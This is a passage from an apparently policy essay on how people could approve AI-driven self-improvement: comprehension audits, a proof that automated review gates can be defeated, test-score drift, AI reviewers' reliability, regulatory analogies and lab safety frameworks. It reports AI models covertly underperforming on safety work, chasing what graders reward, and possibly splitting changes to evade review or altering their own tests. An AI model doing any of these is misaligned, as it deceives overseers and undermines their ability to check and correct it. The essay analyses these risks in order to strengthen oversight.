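4. For up to about ninety minutes, the contributors explain what they made, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.
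5. The auditors grade the contributors' understanding and write a report, which the contributors can appeal to a review board.

The auditors expect different depths of understanding on different subjects:

| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, the behaviour of the code, the process that led to the main decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results |
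| Limited | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour, only as far as the industry generally understands them |

In case 3, the month of agent research, the questions about process might be the hardest. The manager would have to explain why the agents changed course and what alternatives they rejected, even though no person made those choices. A manager who couldn't explain how the agents reached a key decision could fail on that basis.

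A contribution passes if, for every question, at least one contributor shows the required depth. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for improvement, if a gap is in a less important area or arose because an expert recently left. A single critical gap is enough to fail it.

After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution and pause the release of every system that depends on it until the contributors have shown that they understand it. The pause also covers systems for internal use, which matters for RSI because a model can help build its successor without being released to the public. If a team keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases.

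Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits. In one, a team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes on the best model. The auditor asks how the software ranks an experiment that stops early, and the team lead says it leaves the experiment out. It actually replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every code change and the automated tests had passed.

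In the other case, an engineer sees a strange result on a benchmark, repeats the test, gets a normal score and reports that one. The engineer can't justify discarding the first result but knows exactly what remains unexplained, so the team passes. The auditors recommend more rigour, but they don't fail people for poor scientific judgment. An approver who understood what they were deciding could therefore pass an audit even if they decided badly.

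### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a sample of a company's work. Suppose a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose *n* contributions at random. If the failures are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula as for hidden flaws over a series of improvement steps.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of catching one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
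|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If understanding has broken down so widely at a company that a quarter of its contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits are almost certain to expose the problem. If only 5% would fail, the chance of finding even one failure in 17 audits is 58%, and the auditors would need 90 audits to raise it to 99%. Even if all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

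The calculation is too optimistic if auditors sometimes pass teams that don't understand their work. Suppose a quarter of contributions have serious gaps but auditors notice only half of them. Each audit then has a 12.5% chance of finding a gap, and a 99% chance of finding at least one takes 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors can improve their odds by following up warning signs, such as a team whose output triples while its review comments dwindle. But audits chosen this way don't give a fair estimate for the whole company, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose at least some contributions at random.

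Random audits can check whether people at a company generally understand what they approve, but they are much worse at finding a single dangerous change. If a company makes 200 contributions in a quarter and one contains a catastrophic flaw that nobody understands, 17 random audits have only an 8.5% chance of including it. The contributions that auditors don't select go ahead without an audit, so random audits can't replace the approval of each major step.

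### Objections

An obvious objection is that nobody fully understands neural networks, including the people who design them. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the audit requires deep understanding only of what engineers have traditionally been able to explain, such as why they chose a design and what their code does. This limit makes the audit feasible but excludes much of what an approver most needs to know. A team could pass without being able to tell whether a new training method has made the model less honest.

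Others might object that large teams have always divided up their knowledge. The audit allows for this by assessing the contributors as a group, though someone must understand how the parts fit together. When an expert leaves an important project, the colleagues who continue the work have about two months to fill the gap. But if the group's knowledge is enough, the manager who signed the approval could say nothing at the meeting and still pass. A ban that required the signer to understand the change would also need to require auditors to question the signer.

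People might cram just before the meeting or secretly use AI during it. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unpredictable follow-up questions, and they would forbid companies to punish individuals for a poor result, so that people have less reason to cheat. Shen and Tamkin's early trials suggest that cheating is a real risk. In one trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next, despite explicit warnings. A supervised conversation should be harder to cheat in than an online quiz. Cramming is a problem only because the audit is meant to test what people knew when they accepted the work, and it would be acceptable preparation if the examination came before the approval.

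For a pilot of 22 audits over three months, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of work for two full-time auditors and 150 hours for the company's staff, not counting initial training and access setup. At that pace, 90 audits would take about 45 weeks. A frontier developer could easily afford more auditors, but few people have both the expertise and the independence. Staff would probably spend more time reading AI-written work so that they can pass than the audits themselves would take, but the audits are meant to encourage that reading.

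No company has yet tried a comprehension audit, and it isn't clear that two auditors would give the same team the same grade. The pilot would aim for at least 90% agreement. Even then, Bodkin and colleagues accept that if the auditors found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work well or the test was too weak.

A more radical objection is that people don't need to understand the code in advance. *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026), a blog post written in reply to Osmani, argues that companies should make understanding easy to regain when they need it. The two developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who questioned the assistant about its code and then scored 86% offer slight support for this.

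Waiting to understand code until something breaks may be a sensible policy for fixing ordinary software. But an approver has to understand a change before consenting to it, and may not know which questions to ask. Lin and colleagues add that someone can read an explanation without being able to reconstruct the reasoning unaided. An explanation from the model that wrote the code is also no more independent than the agents' own summary in case 3.

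## Approval when AI systems do the checking

A company whose staff can't read everything its agents produce will probably have other AI systems read it. In case 3, the month of agent research, a reviewing model could go through the logs, rerun the main experiments and send the manager a page ending in "accept" or "reject". If the manager then signs off, a human has literally approved the change but may have added nothing to the AI's verdict.

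People often consent based on advice they can't check. A patient who agrees to an operation usually can't follow all of the surgeon's reasoning, but the consent is still the patient's own. The patient knows what the operation is for and has reasons to trust the surgeon that don't come from the surgeon, such as a medical licence. For a signature on an AI's recommendation to count as human approval, the signer likewise needs reasons to trust the AI that don't come from the AI. The signer must also be able to refuse when the recommendation is bad. Otherwise the recommendation is the real decision, as the credit score was in SCHUFA.

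A long run of acceptances doesn't show whether the manager is capable of refusing. To find out, the company could attach a favourable recommendation to a change with a known, serious flaw. If the manager approves it, the AI reviewer is in effect the approver, and the question is then whether an automated reviewer should have that role.

### A limit on automated gates

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) asks what an automated gate can guarantee. A gate is a check that must return "accept" before a change takes effect. It could be a set of tests or a model that reviews other models' work.

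In this model, an agent is a program. One file can hold everything that makes up the agent, including its weights and code, and another can hold its proposed replacement. The gate, which decides whether to approve the replacement, examines both files and must always reach an answer. Each agent also has a true score for how good it is. It may be impossible to compute this score, because it can depend on everything the agent would ever do.

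Ideally, a gate would have two properties:

- **Soundness:** every replacement it accepts has a higher true score than the current agent.
- **Completeness:** it accepts every replacement that has a higher true score.

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can have both properties for all possible programs. Their proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0, and someone claims to have a perfect gate. It is then possible to write a replacement that does the following:

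1. It runs the gate's code to find out whether the gate would accept this very replacement.
2. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this program, the program scores 0, which is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the program scores 1, which is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The program has to run the gate's check on its own full code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a classic result in computer science, guarantees that such programs exist.

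Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old, but they add an explicit construction of a program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. This is an extreme version of a familiar problem, in which agents that can predict what a reviewer rewards may aim for that instead of doing good work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, even when the user wanted something else.

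Some obvious improvements to the gate don't remove the limit. The limit still applies if the gate makes random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on any given case. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists, and agents can learn how the gate behaves from its past decisions. A panel of AI reviewers has the same limit as a single reviewer because one program could simulate the whole panel.

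### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case. A gate could fail on a few contrived programs and still be right about everything a developer's agents actually propose.

It also rules out only a gate that has both properties, accepting every good change and no bad ones. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, but it is useless. A more useful gate would accept a change only if it came with a mathematical proof that the change was an improvement. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program of this kind, the Gödel machine. Such a gate never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Missing good changes should trouble a developer in a race more than supporters of a red line, who have already accepted that some benefits will be lost. In practice, though, nobody knows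 how to prove that a new training method leaves a large language model as honest as before.

Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't purely a program. Human approval might therefore do something that automation can't, but this doesn't show that people judge changes any better. If the person always copies the AI's recommendation, even that possibility disappears, because the AI and the person together give exactly the same answers as the AI alone, and the same program defeats both.

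Guarantees are possible again if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed time. It can then try them all and accept one that scores higher on the test, if there is one. The troublesome program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which would exceed the time limit. But this guarantee covers only the test score, not the true score.

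### How the test score can rise while the true score falls

Moser and colleagues show how much the two scores can diverge over several rounds. In a small case of their construction, a test has six questions and allows one minute for each. The true score counts every correct answer, however long it takes, while the test score counts only those given within the minute.

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Test score | True score |
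|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes the agent fast on one question and wrong on another. The test score reflects only the gain, because the agent used to answer the second question too late to get credit. After three changes, the agent can correctly answer only half as many questions as before. Even if no agent cheated, a manager who approved all three changes would have received an accurate report each time that the test score had gone up.

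The example shows that drift is possible, not that real agents will behave this way. But every test leaves something out, and it may be something other than response speed. If a company tests only coding ability, for instance, a series of changes could make the model better at coding but less honest, and every change would pass.

Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger budget. If the late answers took just over a minute, a two-minute limit would reveal a drop in the score from six to five after the first change. It is still unknown how fast drift can grow when agents adapt to the schedule of these larger tests. An approver should therefore ask for evidence from tests that the agents weren't trying to pass, as well as the routine score.

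### How well AI systems judge research

AI systems do well at research when there is a score to improve. Anthropic found that its agents' best method for reducing deception in a small model outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. But an AI reviewer also has to judge work that has no agreed score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences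 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every other model's score could be explained by chance.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to rank models reliably. But there is no evidence in the results that more capable agents are automatically better judges of research.

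The models' mistakes also weaken the claim that AI reviewers are at least consistent. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

The researchers were not very reliable either. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose to 68% only after Baig and colleagues dropped the preferences that people were not strongly confident in after the discussion. The 77% figure therefore applies to relatively clear cases, while an approver would have to judge the difficult ones too.

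A reader of the announcement of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had put in enough effort to give a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used little computing and, as far as the reader could tell, had no web search. Effort does seem to matter, since Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The benchmark also treats researchers' preferences as the right answer, so a model could lose points for correctly predicting that an unpopular project would succeed. Choosing between proposals also differs from checking a finished training method, which a reviewer can test.

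The weakness in judging proposals still matters for approval, because someone has to decide whether a line of research is worth the risk before there are any results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found in blinded expert reviews that AI-written research proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. An approver who judges a proposal by how professional it looks is therefore likely to overrate the AI's work.

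### AI reviewers as critics

The main argument for AI-assisted review is that there is too much work for people to review it all, and an imperfect AI reviewer is better than none. An AI reviewer can also apply the same checks to the last change of the day as to the first. A company can catch some of its inconsistent judgments by having it compare each pair of options in both orders.

AI critiques could also help people see errors for themselves. If a reviewing model flags that a safety monitor now returns empty results, an engineer can open the file and look. The engineer then decides based on the code, and the AI has only shown where to find the problem. A bare "accept" gives the engineer nothing to check. This kind of help seems well suited to some human errors. Baig and colleagues found that in 17% of the disagreements between researchers, one had misread the proposal, and in another 9%,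 one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

The case for relying on people until AI reviewers have proved trustworthy is that AI reviewers may be biased or dishonest as well as mistaken. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a serious flaw in a reviewer from the same model family as the agents it reviews. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that an OpenAI model silently did worse on safety research than it could have. A model that does this as a researcher might also do it as a reviewer. A company could test its AI reviewers by planting flaws for them to find, but a model that recognises the test may try harder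 than usual.

Requiring human review has a drawback too, because agents can then produce only as much research as people can read. Developers would not welcome that limit, though supporters of a ban might.

One compromise lets AI reviewers reject a change or raise concerns about it, but never accept it by themselves. A person would still need their own reasons for accepting it. This resembles the one-sided checks that Moser and colleagues recommend, which give up some good changes for the sake of safety. For a major improvement step, the signer could study the evidence and write down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. A comprehension audit could later test whether the signer understood more than the AI's summary.

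This compromise fails if people count a change as approved because the AI didn't flag it. If an AI reviewer flags 40 of 1,000 changes and staff read only those, the AI has in effect approved the other 960. *IDEAlign* (2026) recommends using AI judges to help filter material, not to replace human review. Its evidence comes from educational data, where a missed item does much less harm than a missed flaw in a training method.

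For routine changes, a company might reasonably accept this risk, but it should then record that an AI approved them. It could also have people read a random sample of the unflagged changes. If ten of the 960 had serious flaws, a sample of 50 would have about a 42% chance of including at least one.

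## One approval for a research programme or one for every step

When a company's staff read only a sample of its routine changes, a person no longer approves each one. Whether an approval clause allows this depends on how much one approval can cover. Step approval means consenting to each improvement step before it takes effect. Programme authorization means consenting once, in advance, to a whole line of AI-run research. In case 3, the month of agent research, step approval would require the manager to approve every change the agents made to their own tools. With programme authorization, the manager would consent on the first day, and the agents could then make any change the terms allowed.

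### What each one costs

Suppose agents propose 300 improvement steps a week and a person needs four hours to review each one. The company then needs 1,200 hours of review a week, or 30 full-time reviewers. If the agents' output grows tenfold, the company needs 300 reviewers. If it keeps only 30, they can spend just 24 minutes on each step.

Hiring more reviewers doesn't speed up research when each step builds on the one before. If each step needs a four-hour review before the next can start, a team working eight-hour days can complete at most two steps a day. Supporters of a ban may welcome this delay, which would act much like a waiting period between models.

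Approving a whole programme once takes far less time than approving every step, but it means consenting to changes that nobody has thought of yet. The manager knows the goal and the starting model on the first day, but by the third week the agents may be working with tools they have rewritten several times.

### How small losses add up

Step approval can also fail when every reviewer does the job properly. Suppose each step may lower the model's score on some safety measure, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, by at most 1% of its current value. If 100 steps in a row each lose the full 1%, the model keeps about 37% of its original score (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 300 steps a week, that takes about a third of a week. The earlier calculation covered flaws that reviewers miss, but here they see every loss and have to accept it under the rule.

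The rule fails because it compares each version only with the previous one. If every version also had to keep at least 95% of the original score, a series of 1% losses would fail at the sixth step. Comparing with the original also makes losses easier to detect, because they add up. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error for a model that gets 90% right is about one percentage point, so a single 1% loss is hard to tell from chance.

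Real changes wouldn't all push in the same direction. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeatedly try to improve its performance on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 cycles per task. They used a drift index to track changes in the meaning, wording, format and statistical distribution of the model's output. A run stopped if the index passed 0.44, if progress stalled, if the risk of losing earlier gains grew too high, or if the model satisfied none of its constraints in a cycle.

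Scores rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, and the model broke no constraints in either area. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8%, and the model broke its constraints 170 times on those tasks, mostly by making things up. Average drift stayed below the threshold in all three areas, but drift trended upward on 68 of the 189 tasks. An approver who saw only the averages would have missed this. Sahoo and colleagues suggest limiting runs to perhaps five to seven cycles, because most of the gains come early.

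These results only weakly support any particular threshold. The index measures how much the output changed, not whether it became less safe, and the paper gives contradictory figures for how many tasks converged (27.5% in one place, 91.5% in another). Improving answers to set tasks is also very different from training a successor. But the experiment shows why an approver should look at the trend over many cycles as well as the latest change.

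### Changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to deal with repeated changes to medical devices that contain AI, because manufacturers want to retrain the software after it goes on sale. A significant change would normally need a new submission to the FDA. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead get approval for a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

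- **A description of the modifications:** the specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software will make them automatically.
- **A modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with the pass marks set in advance.
- **An impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

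A manufacturer might plan to retrain scan-reading software on data from more patients, or to make it work with another company's scanner. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. It can't rely on the plan to give the device a new intended use. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan's protocol should require it to record the failure and abandon the change.

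A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that doesn't follow the protocol, will probably need a new submission. So will most changes to the plan itself. The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a change fits the plan and must document its analysis. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and may seize the device or seek an injunction.

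The FDA also wants manufacturers to test each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, which would expose a long series of 1% losses. US law has a similar safeguard for devices that qualify for sale because they are equivalent to an existing one. They must be compared with the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a later submission.

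A plan of this kind is closer to a set of approvals for individual steps, given in advance, than to a general permission to improve the device. The FDA has to decide on every modification in the plan. It recommends including only a limited number, each specific enough to test, which would exclude an entry such as "find a better training method".

The EU's AI Act also has an exception for planned changes. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* defines this as a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider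 planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial.

"May affect" is a low threshold, so the provider can't wait for proof that a change has caused a problem. But according to The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, seven of the eight categories on the Act's main high-risk list need only an internal assessment. These include employment and access to essential services such as credit. In those categories, the provider writes the plan, assesses it and makes the first judgment about whether a later change falls outside it. An approval clause that worked the same way would leave the decision to the developer's own staff.

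### Changes that need the regulator's consent

American nuclear plants don't need to list their changes in advance. Each operator has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates possible accidents. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can change the plant or its procedures, or run a new test, without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). There are two exceptions. One is a change that requires an amendment to the technical specifications in the licence. The other covers eight kinds of effect, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, lists in full. The operator needs a licence amendment before making a change that would:

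1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident already evaluated in the report occurs;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already evaluated;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any already evaluated;
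6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already evaluated;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation used in the report's safety analyses or to establish the plant's design bases.

The operator decides whether any of these applies. It has to keep a written evaluation with its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

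Because the list describes effects on safety, it can cover changes nobody predicted, which an FDA-style plan can't. The eighth item would be especially useful in AI research, where agents might otherwise change the tests used to judge their own work. The first four would be much harder to apply because they depend on a list of evaluated accidents and some idea of how likely each one is. Frontier developers have no comparable list, and Anthropic rates the chance of hidden misalignment in words rather than numbers.

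The nuclear rule may also let small changes accumulate. It compares each change with the safety report "as updated", which includes earlier changes the operator made under the same rule. On the wording alone, a long series of minimal increases could add up to a large one without triggering any of the first four items. The seventh item guards against this better, because it protects a limit that the operator can't alter without the NRC's consent, however small the steps towards it.

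Governments can also relax the rules on changes. Power Magazine reports that on 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 reforms to reactor licensing and oversight. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes a part of the package that would give companies more flexibility to make design changes under two related sets of rules, Parts 52 and 53.

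### Tiers for genetic engineering

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts genetic engineering experiments by hazard. Its guidelines on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have joined together) apply to institutions that receive its funding for such research. Each institution has a biosafety committee that does most of the reviewing. The NIH guidelines have six tiers:

| Tier | Example | Consent needed |
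|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make disease harder to control | NIH director and local committee, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| III-B | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's science policy office and local committee |
| III-C | Transferring engineered genes into human volunteers | Local committee, plus any other required approvals |
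| III-D | Adding genes to a microbe that causes human disease | Local committee, before work starts |
| III-E | Experiments using only material from harmless microbes | Notice to the local committee when work starts, with its review afterwards |
| III-F | Exempt experiments | None under the guidelines |

When registering a tier III-D experiment, the researcher states where the DNA comes from, which organism will receive it and how the laboratory will contain it, so the approval covers a particular experiment under particular conditions. Researchers need NIH's express approval to use a containment level different from the one in the guidelines. The guidelines also specify which kinds of experiment belong in which tier, so researchers can't declare an experiment minor themselves.

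NIH can also reuse an earlier decision. A proposed III-A experiment doesn't need the director's approval if NIH staff find that it has no substantive differences from one the director has already approved, and no relevant new information has emerged. An AI regulator could do the same for a training method it had already examined, though a method that was safe for one model may not be safe for a more capable one.

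NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a new policy to replace the guidelines. Under the August draft, a local committee's approval would last no more than three years, after which the researcher would have to apply from scratch. The researcher would also need approval before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment. A single committee member could approve minor amendments and some kinds of lower-risk research, but would have to notify the full committee. The current guidelines don't allow such delegation (NIH, 2026).

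Delegation would suit AI research better than simple notice. Someone would still have to approve each small change, but the company wouldn't need to convene the committee for each one. The committee could also look through the delegated approvals for a series of small changes that add up to a large one.

### How the rules would apply to cases 2, 3 and 4

An FDA-style plan fits case 2, in which a model generates training data for its successor under an agreed recipe. The approver could authorize the recipe, the tests and the pass marks in advance. But the plan would also have to name the model that generates the data. Switching to another model should require new approval, because that model could pass on different flaws.

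In case 3, nobody can describe the new training method in advance, because the agents' task is to invent it. A person can authorize experiments within set limits but can't give informed consent to the result, so using the method to train a major new model would need its own approval. Meanwhile, the company could apply nuclear-style triggers to the agents' changes to their own tools. The agents could adopt a faster way to search files without asking, but they would need consent before changing their monitoring, their permissions or the tests of their work. A person would have to check how the agents classified these changes, because agents that learned to avoid delays might split one large change into several that each looked small.

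Case 4, in which a deployed model keeps updating its own weights, is closest to what the EU exception was written for. The FDA is also willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. A developer could set such boundaries and have the updates stop whenever the model crossed one, but it would need to test each update against the original model. If it tested each update only against the last, a model that updated itself every hour and could lose 1% each time could reach the 37% level in just over four days.

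Whether advance consent of this kind satisfies an approval clause depends on the wording. The Global Call's "authorization" could easily cover it, but under the Beijing statement people would also have to take part in the work afterwards. If a clause requires someone to approve each step beforehand, a plan that lists specific changes might qualify, but a general permission for agents to improve the model would not.

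### What a bounded authorization would contain

For the experiments in case 3, an authorization could combine the FDA's fixed tests, the nuclear rule's triggers and the expiry date in NIH's draft. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Agents may test new training methods on small trial models. They may not change their own weights, permissions or monitoring, or the tests that judge their work. |
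| Compute ceiling | All experiments together may use no more than 1% of the computing that trained the company's current best model, and no single run more than 0.1%. |
| Capability limits | No trial model may exceed the current best model on an agreed set of dangerous-ability tests. |
| Baseline | Each accepted version must keep at least 95% of the starting version's score on every agreed safety measure and must also be compared with the previous version. |
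| Classification | A named person who doesn't work on the project decides which changes are small and records the reasons. Doubtful cases count as large. |
| Fresh consent | The company needs separate approval to use a new method in a full-scale training run, and again before the resulting model does any research. |
| Expiry | The authorization ends after 30 days or 1,000 accepted changes, whichever comes first. Renewal requires a new review. |
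| Stop conditions | Work stops if a model crosses a limit, monitoring fails, logs are missing or an agent attempts an unauthorized run. Only the approver can restart it. |

The compute ceiling becomes less strict as the research succeeds. If the agents find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the same ceiling allows models that would previously have needed ten times the ceiling. The capability limits are meant to prevent this, but low test scores can understate a model's abilities, so the approver should also lower the ceiling whenever training becomes more efficient.

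An authorization needs a limit on the number of changes, because time limits borrowed from slower fields would allow far too many. At 300 changes a week, a company could make 31,200 changes during the 24 months a nuclear operator has between reports, and 46,800 during the three years in NIH's draft. With a limit of 1,000 changes, the authorization would last a little over three weeks at that pace. If the agents became ten times faster, it would run out in less than three days.

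Some stop conditions should take effect without a person having to notice a problem. For example, the company's computing system can refuse a run that exceeds the ceiling, whereas an instruction to the agents works only if they follow it. Sahoo and colleagues ended each run as soon as any one of their stopping rules applied. Under the same approach, a good result on one measure could not offset a bad one on another.

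An authorization like this would reduce the amount of review, but the amount would still grow with the agents' output. Suppose it takes ten minutes to classify each of the 300 weekly changes, and 5% are large enough to need a 20-hour review. That comes to 350 hours a week, which would take about nine full-time reviewers instead of 30. If the agents produced ten times as many changes, the company would need about 88 reviewers. If it couldn't find that many qualified people, it would have to slow the agents down or persuade the approver to count more changes as small.

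## Who may give the approval

If an approver can count large changes as small, or renew an authorization whenever it runs out, the approver decides how much an approval clause restrains anyone. The Beijing statement and the Global Call do not specify the approver. Developers could approve their own research, national regulators could do it, or governments could give the job to an international body. At present, only developers routinely give anything like this approval, under rules they wrote themselves.

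### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that defines dangerous levels of ability and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. All three frameworks include thresholds for automated AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two tests, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is whether AI progress has sped up dramatically. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without such help. Automation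 must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If bigger computers and better methods together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this second test in July to address cases such as AI doubling the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it. Progress then looks the same as before, though it would be much slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. That is reasonable for a test meant to detect a runaway process, but it also means that AI can take over much of a company's research without triggering the test. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

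OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

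Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, defines separate levels for speed and automation. A model reaches the "acceleration" level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

| Company | Automation test | Speed test | Who decides |
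|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems set to accelerate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
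| Google DeepMind | A model could do all the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | AI use has substantially accelerated progress | An "appropriate governance function" |

The speed tests could produce different results for the same company. Suppose an improvement that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes eight, making progress two and a half times as fast. That might cross Anthropic's threshold. It would not cross OpenAI's until the time fell to four weeks, and whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means.

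The planned responses also vary. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic plans stronger measures at its threshold, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for problems, but it doesn't promise to stop. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached either level or puts it to high-risk use inside the company, but not before it continues development.

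### Who signs

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

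At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership also makes all final decisions, with or without the group's input, and the board can reverse them.

Google DeepMind doesn't identify its "appropriate governance function", and its section on governance is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls that section thin and finds little external accountability. But the framework comes closest to an approval clause in one respect, because its definition of high-risk internal use includes automating AI research. Once a model has reached one of the levels, somebody must approve before it starts that work.

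OpenAI has since added something similar. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, Astra and similar models must pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before anyone at the company can use them.

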